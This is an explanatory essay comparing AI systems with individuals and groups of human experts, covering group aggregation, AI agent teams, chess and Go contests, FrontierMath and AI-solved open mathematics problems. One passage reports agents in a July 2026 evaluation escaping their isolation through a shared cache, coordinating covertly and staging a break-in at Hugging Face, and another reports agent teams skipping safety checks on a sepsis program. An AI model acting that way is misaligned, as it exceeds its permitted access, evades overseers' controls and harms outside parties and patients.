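Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that a person working with an AI can do better than the AI alone. They analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could converse with GPT-4o beat both. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. Conversation seems to have been important. In a second set of experiments, the AI gave advice and an explanation but people could not reply, and people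 with this advice did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it got 29% of questions wrong, so its partner had many errors to correct. The gain may shrink with better models, as it did in chess. The evidence that pairs do worse than the AI also has limits. Only a small share of the experiments tested the AI alone, their results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to cover older models. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and does not establish the cause.

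In principle, a pair never has to do worse than its AI, because the person can accept every answer. Pairs do worse when the person doesn't know when to accept the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI cannot be predicted from their ability to solve problems on their own. A mediocre AI could therefore pass the human obsolescence test because its partners were badly chosen and none of them managed to improve on its answers. The AI that was right only 73% of the time would have passed with the people in that experiment.

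A definition that lets experts use AI must therefore say which AI. If they can use the machine they are competing against, a well-run group can always tie by submitting the machine's own answers, so no machine could beat it. If they can use only last year's best model, the contest mostly measures a year of progress in AI. Banning AI, as the 2010 date nearly does, gives a clearer result, but it compares the machine with a kind of group that no longer exists.

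### A group nobody can assemble, and a machine that may be many

Nobody could run these comparisons as written. Paying 30,000 experts $150,000 a year each for ten years would cost $45 billion for one problem, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. Nobody could make the experts forget what they have learned since 2010, either. People would have to judge how well the experts would have done, so two people who agree on the definition could still disagree about whether a machine had met it.

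The record of real research fields can partly substitute for a direct test of a group of experts. If a machine solves a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades, it has done something the field had not. But the field never put all its members on that problem for ten years under good management, so its failure is weaker evidence about what such a group could do. How well real groups work together is a separate question.

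It is just as hard to decide whether copies of a model count as one machine or many. Suppose one copy works about as well as a median engineer, and 100,000 copies outperform a company of 10,000 engineers. If the copies count as one machine, it has outperformed a large group of experts, but if they count as 100,000 workers, a team of average engineers has outperformed a smaller team.

The copies could be counted as one mind or as many. They resemble a single mind because they start with the same abilities and memories and can share what they learn far faster than people can. But each works on its own task and soon knows things that the others do not. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so 100,000 of them may contribute less than 100,000 people with different training would. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much such a uniform group gains from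 working together. They still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level copies would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single copy was one.

Giving both sides the same budget would avoid having to count minds, but the result would change with the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The same model could therefore lose to a group of experts now and beat an equally expensive group six years later.

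### One vaccine under five definitions

Vaccine development shows how much these details matter. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, after large trials. To be ten times faster, a machine would have about five hours if the task ends with the design, or about five weeks if it ends with proof that the vaccine works. The five-week deadline is practically impossible to meet, because volunteers received their two doses four weeks apart and researchers then had to wait for some of them to fall ill.

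Whether a superintelligence is compared with one expert or a group matters as much. No one designs, manufactures and tests a modern vaccine alone, so beating the best individual at this task would be easy. The table applies each definition to the task and lists which of these details it leaves open: the group's size, selection, coordination, budget, tools and deadline.

| Definition | What the machine has to do | What the definition leaves open |
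|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Design a much better vaccine than the best individual could | Budget, tools, deadline |
| Ngo, one-year AGI | Beat most individual experts who each have a year | Selection (who counts as an expert), budget, tools, any deadline for the machine |
| Ngo, superintelligence | Beat all eight billion people working together for a year | Coordination, budget, tools, any deadline for the machine |
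| Genewein and colleagues, main definition | Reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, and finish in about a year or less | Exact size, selection (the mix of specialists), budget |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Design a vaccine that is virtually as good as the one it would design with a large group of people | All six, since "large" is the only description of the group |

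## What a group of specialists adds to its members

How well a group does depends on how it combines its members' work, as well as on its members, budget and tools. Suppose three doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions about scans. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. As a group, they will be right 90% of the time if they always follow the best doctor, but only about 79% of the time if they take a majority vote.

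| How the group gets its score | Share right |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen member answers | 70% |
| The majority decides | 79% |
| The best member always answers | 90% |
| One right answer among the three is enough | 98% |
| All three have to be right | 32% |

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks in a similar way, by whether the result depends on the sum of the members' contributions, their average, the best one or the worst one.

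The 98% is a pooled score, which counts a question as solved if any member solves it. A group that has to choose one of its members' answers can't score higher than this, and it only scores as high if it chooses the right answer whenever a member has it.

The last row describes a chain, in which any doctor's mistake ruins the treatment. One doctor might read the scan, another choose the drug and the third set the dose. In a chain, improving the weakest link usually helps most. Making the best doctor perfect would raise the score from 32% to 36%, while raising one of the others from 60% to 70% would bring it to 38%.

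### Averages, votes and shared errors

A group can average its members' numerical estimates, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If three engineers expect a job to take 80, 95 and 130 days and it takes 100, their average is off by less than two days, while the closest engineer is off by five. If they had guessed 110, 120 and 130, the average would have been off by 20 days and the closest engineer by only 10. The error of the average is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates, but it can easily be larger than the error of the best estimate.

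For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If n voters (an odd number) are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With p = 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time and 101 voters about 98%. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

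The theorem applies when all voters are equally able, which is rarely true of specialists. Among the three doctors, the two weaker ones can outvote the best, so the majority is right less often than she is. The best weighting gives each vote the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which is 2.2 for the best doctor and 0.4 for each of the others. Her vote then outweighs the other two combined, so no system of voting can make this group more accurate than its best member.

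Independence matters even more. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to convert a group of N members whose answers have a correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, the 101 voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, so their majority is right roughly 68% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent. Adding more voters never raises the equivalent number of independent voters above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

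### Mixing and routing two specialists

The choice of rule also determines whether a generalist machine beats a pair of specialists. The earlier Legg-Hutter score example, with specialists A and B, machine M, and three environments weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, can illustrate this.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A acts everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
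| B acts everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| A coin toss picks A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| The right specialist always acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6125 |

M scores higher than the coin toss in every environment, and the perfectly routed pair scores higher than M in every environment, so neither result depends on the weights.

If a fair coin toss decides whether to act as agent A or agent B throughout, the resulting mixture's intelligence score is exactly halfway between theirs. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved the general result in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, with the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot in mind. Their mixture draws one agent at the start, with fixed probabilities, and acts as that agent throughout. Its expected reward in any environment is the average of its members' expected rewards,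 weighted by those probabilities, so its intelligence score is the same weighted average of their scores.

That is obvious for a real lottery, but in Legg and Hutter's mathematics an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, so it can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Alexander and colleagues solve this by having the mixture infer from its own past actions which member it is probably acting as. Suppose one member always turns left first and the other turns left half the time. With equal weights, the mixture turns left with probability 0.75. If it turns left, the first member's weight rises to 2/3. If it turns right, it acts as the second member from then on.

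A mixture of this kind cannot beat its best member, so any advantage of working together must come from something else, such as routing each environment to the right specialist. If the pair chooses correctly with probability q in each environment, it scores 0.875 × q, and it beats M only if q is above 70%.

### A coder, a writer and a machine

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use a different rule in an economic model of firms that employ people, AI systems or both. In their main example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills,

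L = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing),

which a low score in either skill pulls down sharply. The coder alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. Together they average 5 at both skills, so their competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

A machine with skills of (4, 4) has a competence of 4. It easily beats either person alone but loses to the pair. A machine with skills of (6, 6) beats the pair, even though the coder is still much better at coding and the writer at writing. By this rule, a machine can beat a team of specialists without beating any of them at their own speciality.

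This result depends on averaging the pair's skills, as if the writer did half of the coding. Imas and colleagues also consider firms that assign workers to the tasks they do best. If the coder does all the coding and the writer all the writing, the pair produces 9 of each. Two copies of the (6, 6) machine, one on each job, produce only 6 of each, so the machine would need a skill of 9 at both to match the pair. Averaging is still the better model when the work can't be divided cleanly and everyone has to do some of everything.

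In the model, the capability envelope is the set of all average profiles that a mix of the available workers could have. For the coder and the writer, it is a straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9). For instance, three coders and one writer average (7, 3), which gives a competence of 4.2. The full envelope has a further dimension for coordination, the ability to work well with others.

Imas and colleagues call an AI superintelligent if it dominates the human envelope. To do this, the machine has to beat the best coder at coding, the best writer at writing and the best coordinator at coordination. Comparing it with every possible team amounts to comparing it with these individuals, because the envelope includes a team made up only of coders, which averages 9 at coding, and no team's average can be higher than its best member's score. The (6, 6) machine beats the pair's competence but falls well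 short of dominating the envelope.

Averaging also leaves out what members can do only together. Three mathematicians may prove a theorem that none of them could have proved alone, which would put the group above its best member even in a single skill. A machine that outperformed every individual at everything might still do worse than such a group.

### What coordination adds

In the same example, output per worker in a firm of m people is

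L × e^(1.75 × m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where c is the workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the growing cost of keeping everyone informed. When c is below 1, output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1.

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best team size is six. Two balanced teams of six produce 165.3 units, while one team of twelve produces 158.9. Raising coordination makes larger firms worthwhile, while raising competence makes firms of every size more productive without changing the best size.

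The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both coding and writing but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.4 units, but one who joins a team of six raises the team's output by 8.3, from 82.7 to 91.0. A test of individual skills would rank the coordinators last and would not measure most of what they contribute.

If c is above 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, and Imas and colleagues call an AI with that property "supercooperative". They point out that copies of a model might achieve this because they can pass their entire working state to each other, whereas people have to summarise what they know. It is still unknown whether any AI will reach a c above 1, and they admit that their formula is somewhat ad hoc. Their figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and can't predict the size of real firms.

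The formula also affects how machines compare with people. A single (6, 6) machine with a coordination of 0.75 would produce 12.1 units, less than the 13.8 units per person of a six-person team, but six copies of it would produce 16.5 units each.

### Process loss in the laboratory

Real groups often do worse than a good rule would allow. Steiner wrote that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process, now called process loss. His main example was the French engineer Max Ringelmann's finding that eight men pulling a rope together exerted only about half the sum of their individual pulls. Some of this loss comes from poor coordination, because the men don't all pull at the same moment, and some from reduced effort.

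Process loss should be measured against the chance that at least one member of the group would solve the problem alone. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, 24 participants solved 56.3% of problems alone and 73.7% in groups of three. The researchers warn that this difference doesn't show any benefit from discussion, because three people are more likely than one to include somebody who knows the answer. If each person fails with probability F, at least one of m people succeeds with probability 1 − F^m. With F = 0.437 and m = 3, that is about 92%, well above the groups' 73.7%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that people fail independently, whereas they tend to fail on the same hard problems.

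A stricter test compares a group with the best of an equal number of people working separately. Psychologists say that a group has weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it beats its best one. According to *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, groups often have trouble achieving even weak synergy.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues had participants work out a secret code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* reports that 760 students took part, alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials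 than the best of the same number of individuals. They also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best individuals on puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum. Both tasks suit groups unusually well, because anyone who makes a correct deduction can prove it to the others.

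It is harder to settle by argument which general rule explains a set of examples. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four matched the best of four individuals at rejecting rules that the evidence had already ruled out, but only the second-best at finding correct rules.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) tested the role of verification more directly. It used two classes of problem that were about equally hard to solve, but one had solutions that were much easier to check. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when checking was easy. When checking is hard, adding members may make a group's decisions worse, because the larger group has more wrong answers to choose from and no reliable way to reject them.

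A group can therefore come close to its pooled score when right answers are easy to recognise. The pooled score may be a poor predictor of what the group will achieve on problems whose answers take years to check.

### A general factor for groups

Some groups may also be better than others at a wide range of tasks, as some people are. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. In their first study, one factor explained 43% of the variance in the groups' scores, about the same share as g explains in individuals. It also predicted how well the groups did on a further, more complex task.

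This factor correlated only weakly with the members' intelligence, at 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Its correlation with their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes was higher, at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

Later studies had conflicting results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking had no benefit. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that the way a group worked together predicted this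 factor better than its members' skills did. Several of these researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication.

The evidence that the factor exists is stronger than the evidence that individual intelligence hardly matters to it. Intelligence can look unimportant when all the students in the groups have similar abilities, just as height would in a league of very tall basketball players. Even a well-established factor would only rank groups that work in similar ways, because the same five people could score differently under a different chairman.

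### Diversity against ability

If several people get stuck at the same point, adding more people like them won't help. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page turned this idea into a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver starts from some solution, improves it as far as their method allows and passes it on. The group stops when nobody can improve it further.

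Suppose there are five possible designs, worth 1 to 5 points. Ann can get from any design to the best one, except that she can't improve on design 3. Averaged over the five starting points, she scores 4.6. Bob can only improve design 1 to design 2 and design 3 to design 4, so he averages 3.4. Ten copies of Ann still average 4.6, because they all get stuck at design 3. Ann and Bob together always reach design 5, because Bob can move the work from 3 to 4 and Ann can finish it.

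The theorem concerns groups drawn from a very large pool of problem solvers. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, and that for each inferior solution, someone in the pool can improve it. Under these and some technical assumptions, a large enough random group outperforms an equally large group of the best individual performers. Hong and Page also simulated solvers searching a ring of 2,000 random values. Ten random solvers averaged about 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for the ten best.

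In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated and argued that the corrected version was trivial. If the pool is large enough, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of one solver, while the random group contains every kind of solver. The theorem's assumptions already imply that the copies sometimes get stuck and that a group with every kind never does. She attributed the random group's advantage in the simulation to randomness rather than diversity.

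Her criticism is fair if the theorem is supposed to show that a varied committee will beat a committee of experts. Real experts are not copies of one another, and a random group of people may contain nobody who can improve on an expert's work. But when AI systems are involved, one side really might consist of copies. Imas and colleagues cite Hong and Page when they contrast teams of different people with copies of a single model. The Ann and Bob example shows that such copies can lose to a mixed team, but not how often they do. A model with no sticking points would not need a teammate like Bob.

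### Teams of AI agents

In experiments, copies of a language model repeat one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. They measured the variety of the final answers as an effective team size. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies of a small model had an effective size of about 1.2. On arithmetic word problems it was 1.8, compared with about 6 when each copy saw only its own earlier answer.

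A team whose members all agree on the right answer has a perfect score but an effective size of 1, so a team can be accurate without variety. Most of the gain in accuracy from debate came from taking a second look at the answer. Revising without seeing anyone else's answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within 3 points of that result. Among the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on effective size. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may behave differently.

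Mixing models creates a new problem, because the team has to work out which member to believe. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four different models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. The table gives the percentage each arrangement got right on five sets of exam-style questions. In the second column, the team had a hint about which member had the most expertise on each question.

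| Question set | Team | Team with hint | Best single model | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but this compares them with the pooled score, for which the "best member" can change with every question. The teams were only one or two points behind the best single model on four of the five sets, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions. They were clearly worse only on MATH-500. With the hint, they beat the best single model on four sets, though a real team would seldom have such a reliable hint.

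The same researchers also had teams of smaller models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster at sea. One member had the correct ranking and the others knew who it was, yet the team's error was 59% larger than the expert's. The other members kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, whereas human teams usually defer once they know who the expert is. Larger AI teams did worse, although compromising protected them from a member told to sabotage the ranking.

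The best way to organise a team depends on the task. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 2 to 16 agents on 30 mathematical problems. The agents were simple search programs, not language models. "Specialists" could take account of few of their teammates' choices, and "generalists" could take account of many. Generalists did better when agents had to coordinate their choices, while specialists with a few generalist mediators did better when goals conflicted.

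Whether links between members helped also depended on how widely each agent could search. When agents could search widely at each step, groups with no links scored 6.7% higher than fully linked groups. When they could take only tiny steps, the fully linked groups scored 7.3% higher. Meluso and colleagues explain that every extra teammate gives an agent more information but also makes its problem more complicated.

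Dividing a job can also leave nobody responsible for part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost over $1,400 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

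With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team, and greater capability didn't reliably make the drop smaller.

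In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they noticed. Each kept to its own module. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close it. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

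The teams did better on one goal and worse on the other, because a program that misses more sepsis cases also treats fewer patients and costs less. But Srinivasan and colleagues show that nine copies of a model can make a different decision from one copy simply because of how they divide the work.

A group can also coordinate well on something other than its assigned task. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared cache and turned it into a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, developed false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, and organised a 700-agent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

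For ordinary work, output still grows much more slowly than the number of agents. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord (2026) that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents would achieve between 9 and 23 times as much as one. This probably understates the value of the extra agents, because the estimates don't include the benefit of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason to use a hundred agents.

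## Contests between groups of experts and stronger players or machines

Laboratory studies usually test small groups on puzzles. A few public contests have pitted a very large or very expert group against a stronger player or machine, which is closer to what the definitions of superintelligence describe.

### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to play him. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team. Each side had a day for every move, and the World Team played whichever move got the most votes. Before voting, people could read the recommendations of four young experts and follow the arguments on a public bulletin board, where the most enthusiastic players posted long analyses, often with help from chess engines. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

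Garry Kasparov could have beaten most of the World Team's voters easily, but he wrote after their game that he had never put so much effort into a game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had comfortably beaten an online team that voted in real time without organised analysis. More time and shared analysis probably explain much of the difference. A small part of the World Team did most of the analysis. Its most influential adviser was Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. Nobody knows how Krush would have done alone with a day for each move, so the game doesn't show whether the World Team played better than its best member would have.

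Voting had drawbacks. At move 58 an email delay kept Krush's analysis from the voters for part of the day, and they chose a move she had not recommended. Plurality voting can also select a bad move when every voter has the analysis. If 60% of voters split evenly between two sound moves and the other 40% choose a blunder, the blunder wins.

One loss is weak evidence that the World was the weaker side. Kasparov had White, which wins perhaps three in ten games between equally strong grandmasters, and he could read his opponents' plans on the bulletin board. The game is better evidence that a crowd of mostly weak players can make a champion work hard if it has a few strong analysts and enough time to listen to them.

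### Five professionals against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, five professional Go players played a single game as a team against AlphaGo. All five (Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang) had won international titles. They could discuss each move, and they had two and a half hours plus overtime. They resigned after 254 moves. In the same week AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none.

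This was a more expert group than the World Team, but it had hours instead of months, and Go offers little work to divide because a good move depends on the whole board. The gap was also very large. Under the Elo system, which players use to rate one another, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game. DeepMind rated this version of AlphaGo at 4,858, more than 1,000 points above the best people. With a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker side scores about 0.3%. Suppose that discussion made the team 200 points stronger than its best member, which would be a big improvement. It would still score only 1%. An improvement of 400 points would bring it to 3%.

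The team would therefore almost certainly have lost even if the discussion had helped a lot. The result shows that five top professionals together were not close to AlphaGo, but it doesn't show how much working together helped. A series of games with handicap stones, which give the weaker side a head start, could have measured that.

### How an amateur beat a stronger program

In 2022, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that anyone can download. Their program played many games against KataGo and learned from the successful ones. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far above human strength, though it played ordinary Go badly and lost to amateurs.

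The attacking program mainly won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of its own stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Most club players would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and in early 2023 beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Developers trained KataGo to resist the attack, but researchers then found new versions that worked.

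Nobody could try this on AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released it. If AlphaGo shared the weakness, the five professionals missed a winning plan in 2017. An amateur with the right preparation can do better than a team of champions without it, so the tools and preparation allowed to the comparison group may matter more than who is in it. The researchers could also practice without limit against a copy of the machine that didn't learn from its defeats, which opponents of a superintelligence might not be able to do.

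### Teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of about 300 mathematics problems, from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that Fields medalists find hard. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT to find out what people would score. About 40 people with PhDs or outstanding undergraduate records formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Members could talk, search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

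The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium setting, solved 5 of the 23 problems (22%), which put it less than one problem ahead of the average team. The teams' pooled score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was 35% and included all 5 problems the model solved.

Epoch AI also reweighted the results because 70% of the contest problems were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. The reweighting raised all the scores.

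| Human figure | People | o4-mini | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | Model |
| Strongest teams | 26% | 22% | People |
| Pooled score of all eight teams | 35% | 22% | People |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37% | Model |
| Pooled score, reweighted | 52% | 37% | People |

The reweighted average is especially easy to misinterpret, because accurate figures could support calling the model either superhuman or subhuman. On the full benchmark, o4-mini scored 19%, about half of what the reweighting predicts. Comparing the adjusted human figure of 30% with the model's measured 19% puts people ahead, but adjusting both scores puts the model ahead.

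The average score understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields, while the pooled score overstates it, because the people had eight attempts and the model had one. The extra attempts added less than independent attempts would have. If every team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the teams would have solved about 81% between them. They solved 35%, because they mostly solved the same problems and 15 of the 23 went unsolved.

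A fair comparison would pool the results of both sides or of neither. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports some evidence that the share of a benchmark a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once.

The teams and o4-mini also spent different amounts of time. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or about 53 person-minutes per problem, whereas o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The teams might have done much better with another week.

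Models have since passed all these human figures. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 88% on the fourth and hardest. The best Claude model had scored below 10% on that fourth tier at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in September on the organization's index of mathematical ability.

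Every FrontierMath problem has an author who knows the answer, so a pooled human score that included all the authors would be close to 100%, leaving a model almost no room to score higher. Testing whether a machine can do what no mathematician can therefore requires problems that nobody has solved.

### A contest with the whole of mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, written in early December 2026, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when mathematicians solved fewer than one a year on average and at most four in any single year. The new rate is more than 60 times the earlier average.

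The 100 most-discussed problems are famous, so ranking by mentions answers an earlier doubt that AI's successes might be limited to neglected problems. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left so many that some had attracted little attention. A machine that solved only neglected problems would be useful, but it would not have outdone a research field.

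djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This weighs against another doubt, that AI might mainly be good at counterexamples. A fast machine can try a great many numbers, and only one has to break a claim about all numbers to refute it, while a proof has to cover every case. The proportion of counterexamples was similar in the largest single batch, which OpenAI released on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among its 372 problems, or 21%.

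### From the zeta function to the Riemann hypothesis

The most important result in that batch concerned prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s, where the sum itself no longer works. The values of s at which the function equals zero control how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some easily understood ones, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

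For more than a century, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region gets narrower farther up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

Under the new bound, the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring constants and logarithms. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the bound on the error there is about 10²¹, or 5% of them. If all the zeros are on the centre line, the bound falls to about 10¹², or one part in 18 billion.

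The proof has a computer-checked version whose statement is only nine lines long, so a mistake in the statement would be hard to hide. Leech and colleagues report that the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving Riemann's conjecture.

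Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, using internal Claude models, according to djbinder. Thousands of mathematicians had failed to prove it over 167 years, despite a million-dollar prize offered since 2000. The proof is as strong an example as any of AI going beyond what a research field had managed. But because a mathematician worked with the models, it shows a human-machine team outperforming people without such machines, and doesn't settle what the models could have done alone.

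### How much effort each side had put in

By definition, no one has solved an open problem, so a machine that solves one is ahead of people on that problem, no matter how many solved problems it would have failed. The sudden change in the rate of solutions is more convincing than any single success, because mathematicians could already try the same problems before 2026.

It is difficult to know how hard people had tried. How often a problem is mentioned is only a rough sign of effort. Hundreds of papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because their results assume it, and the people who wrote them may never have spent a day trying to prove it. Many mathematicians avoid famous problems because years of failure can end a career.

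Human experts also increasingly use AI in their own work. Epoch AI found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

The missing figures for the AI mostly concern guidance and failed attempts. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these results. A prompt could contain just the problem, or it could suggest a promising approach, and finding one may be a large part of the work in mathematics.

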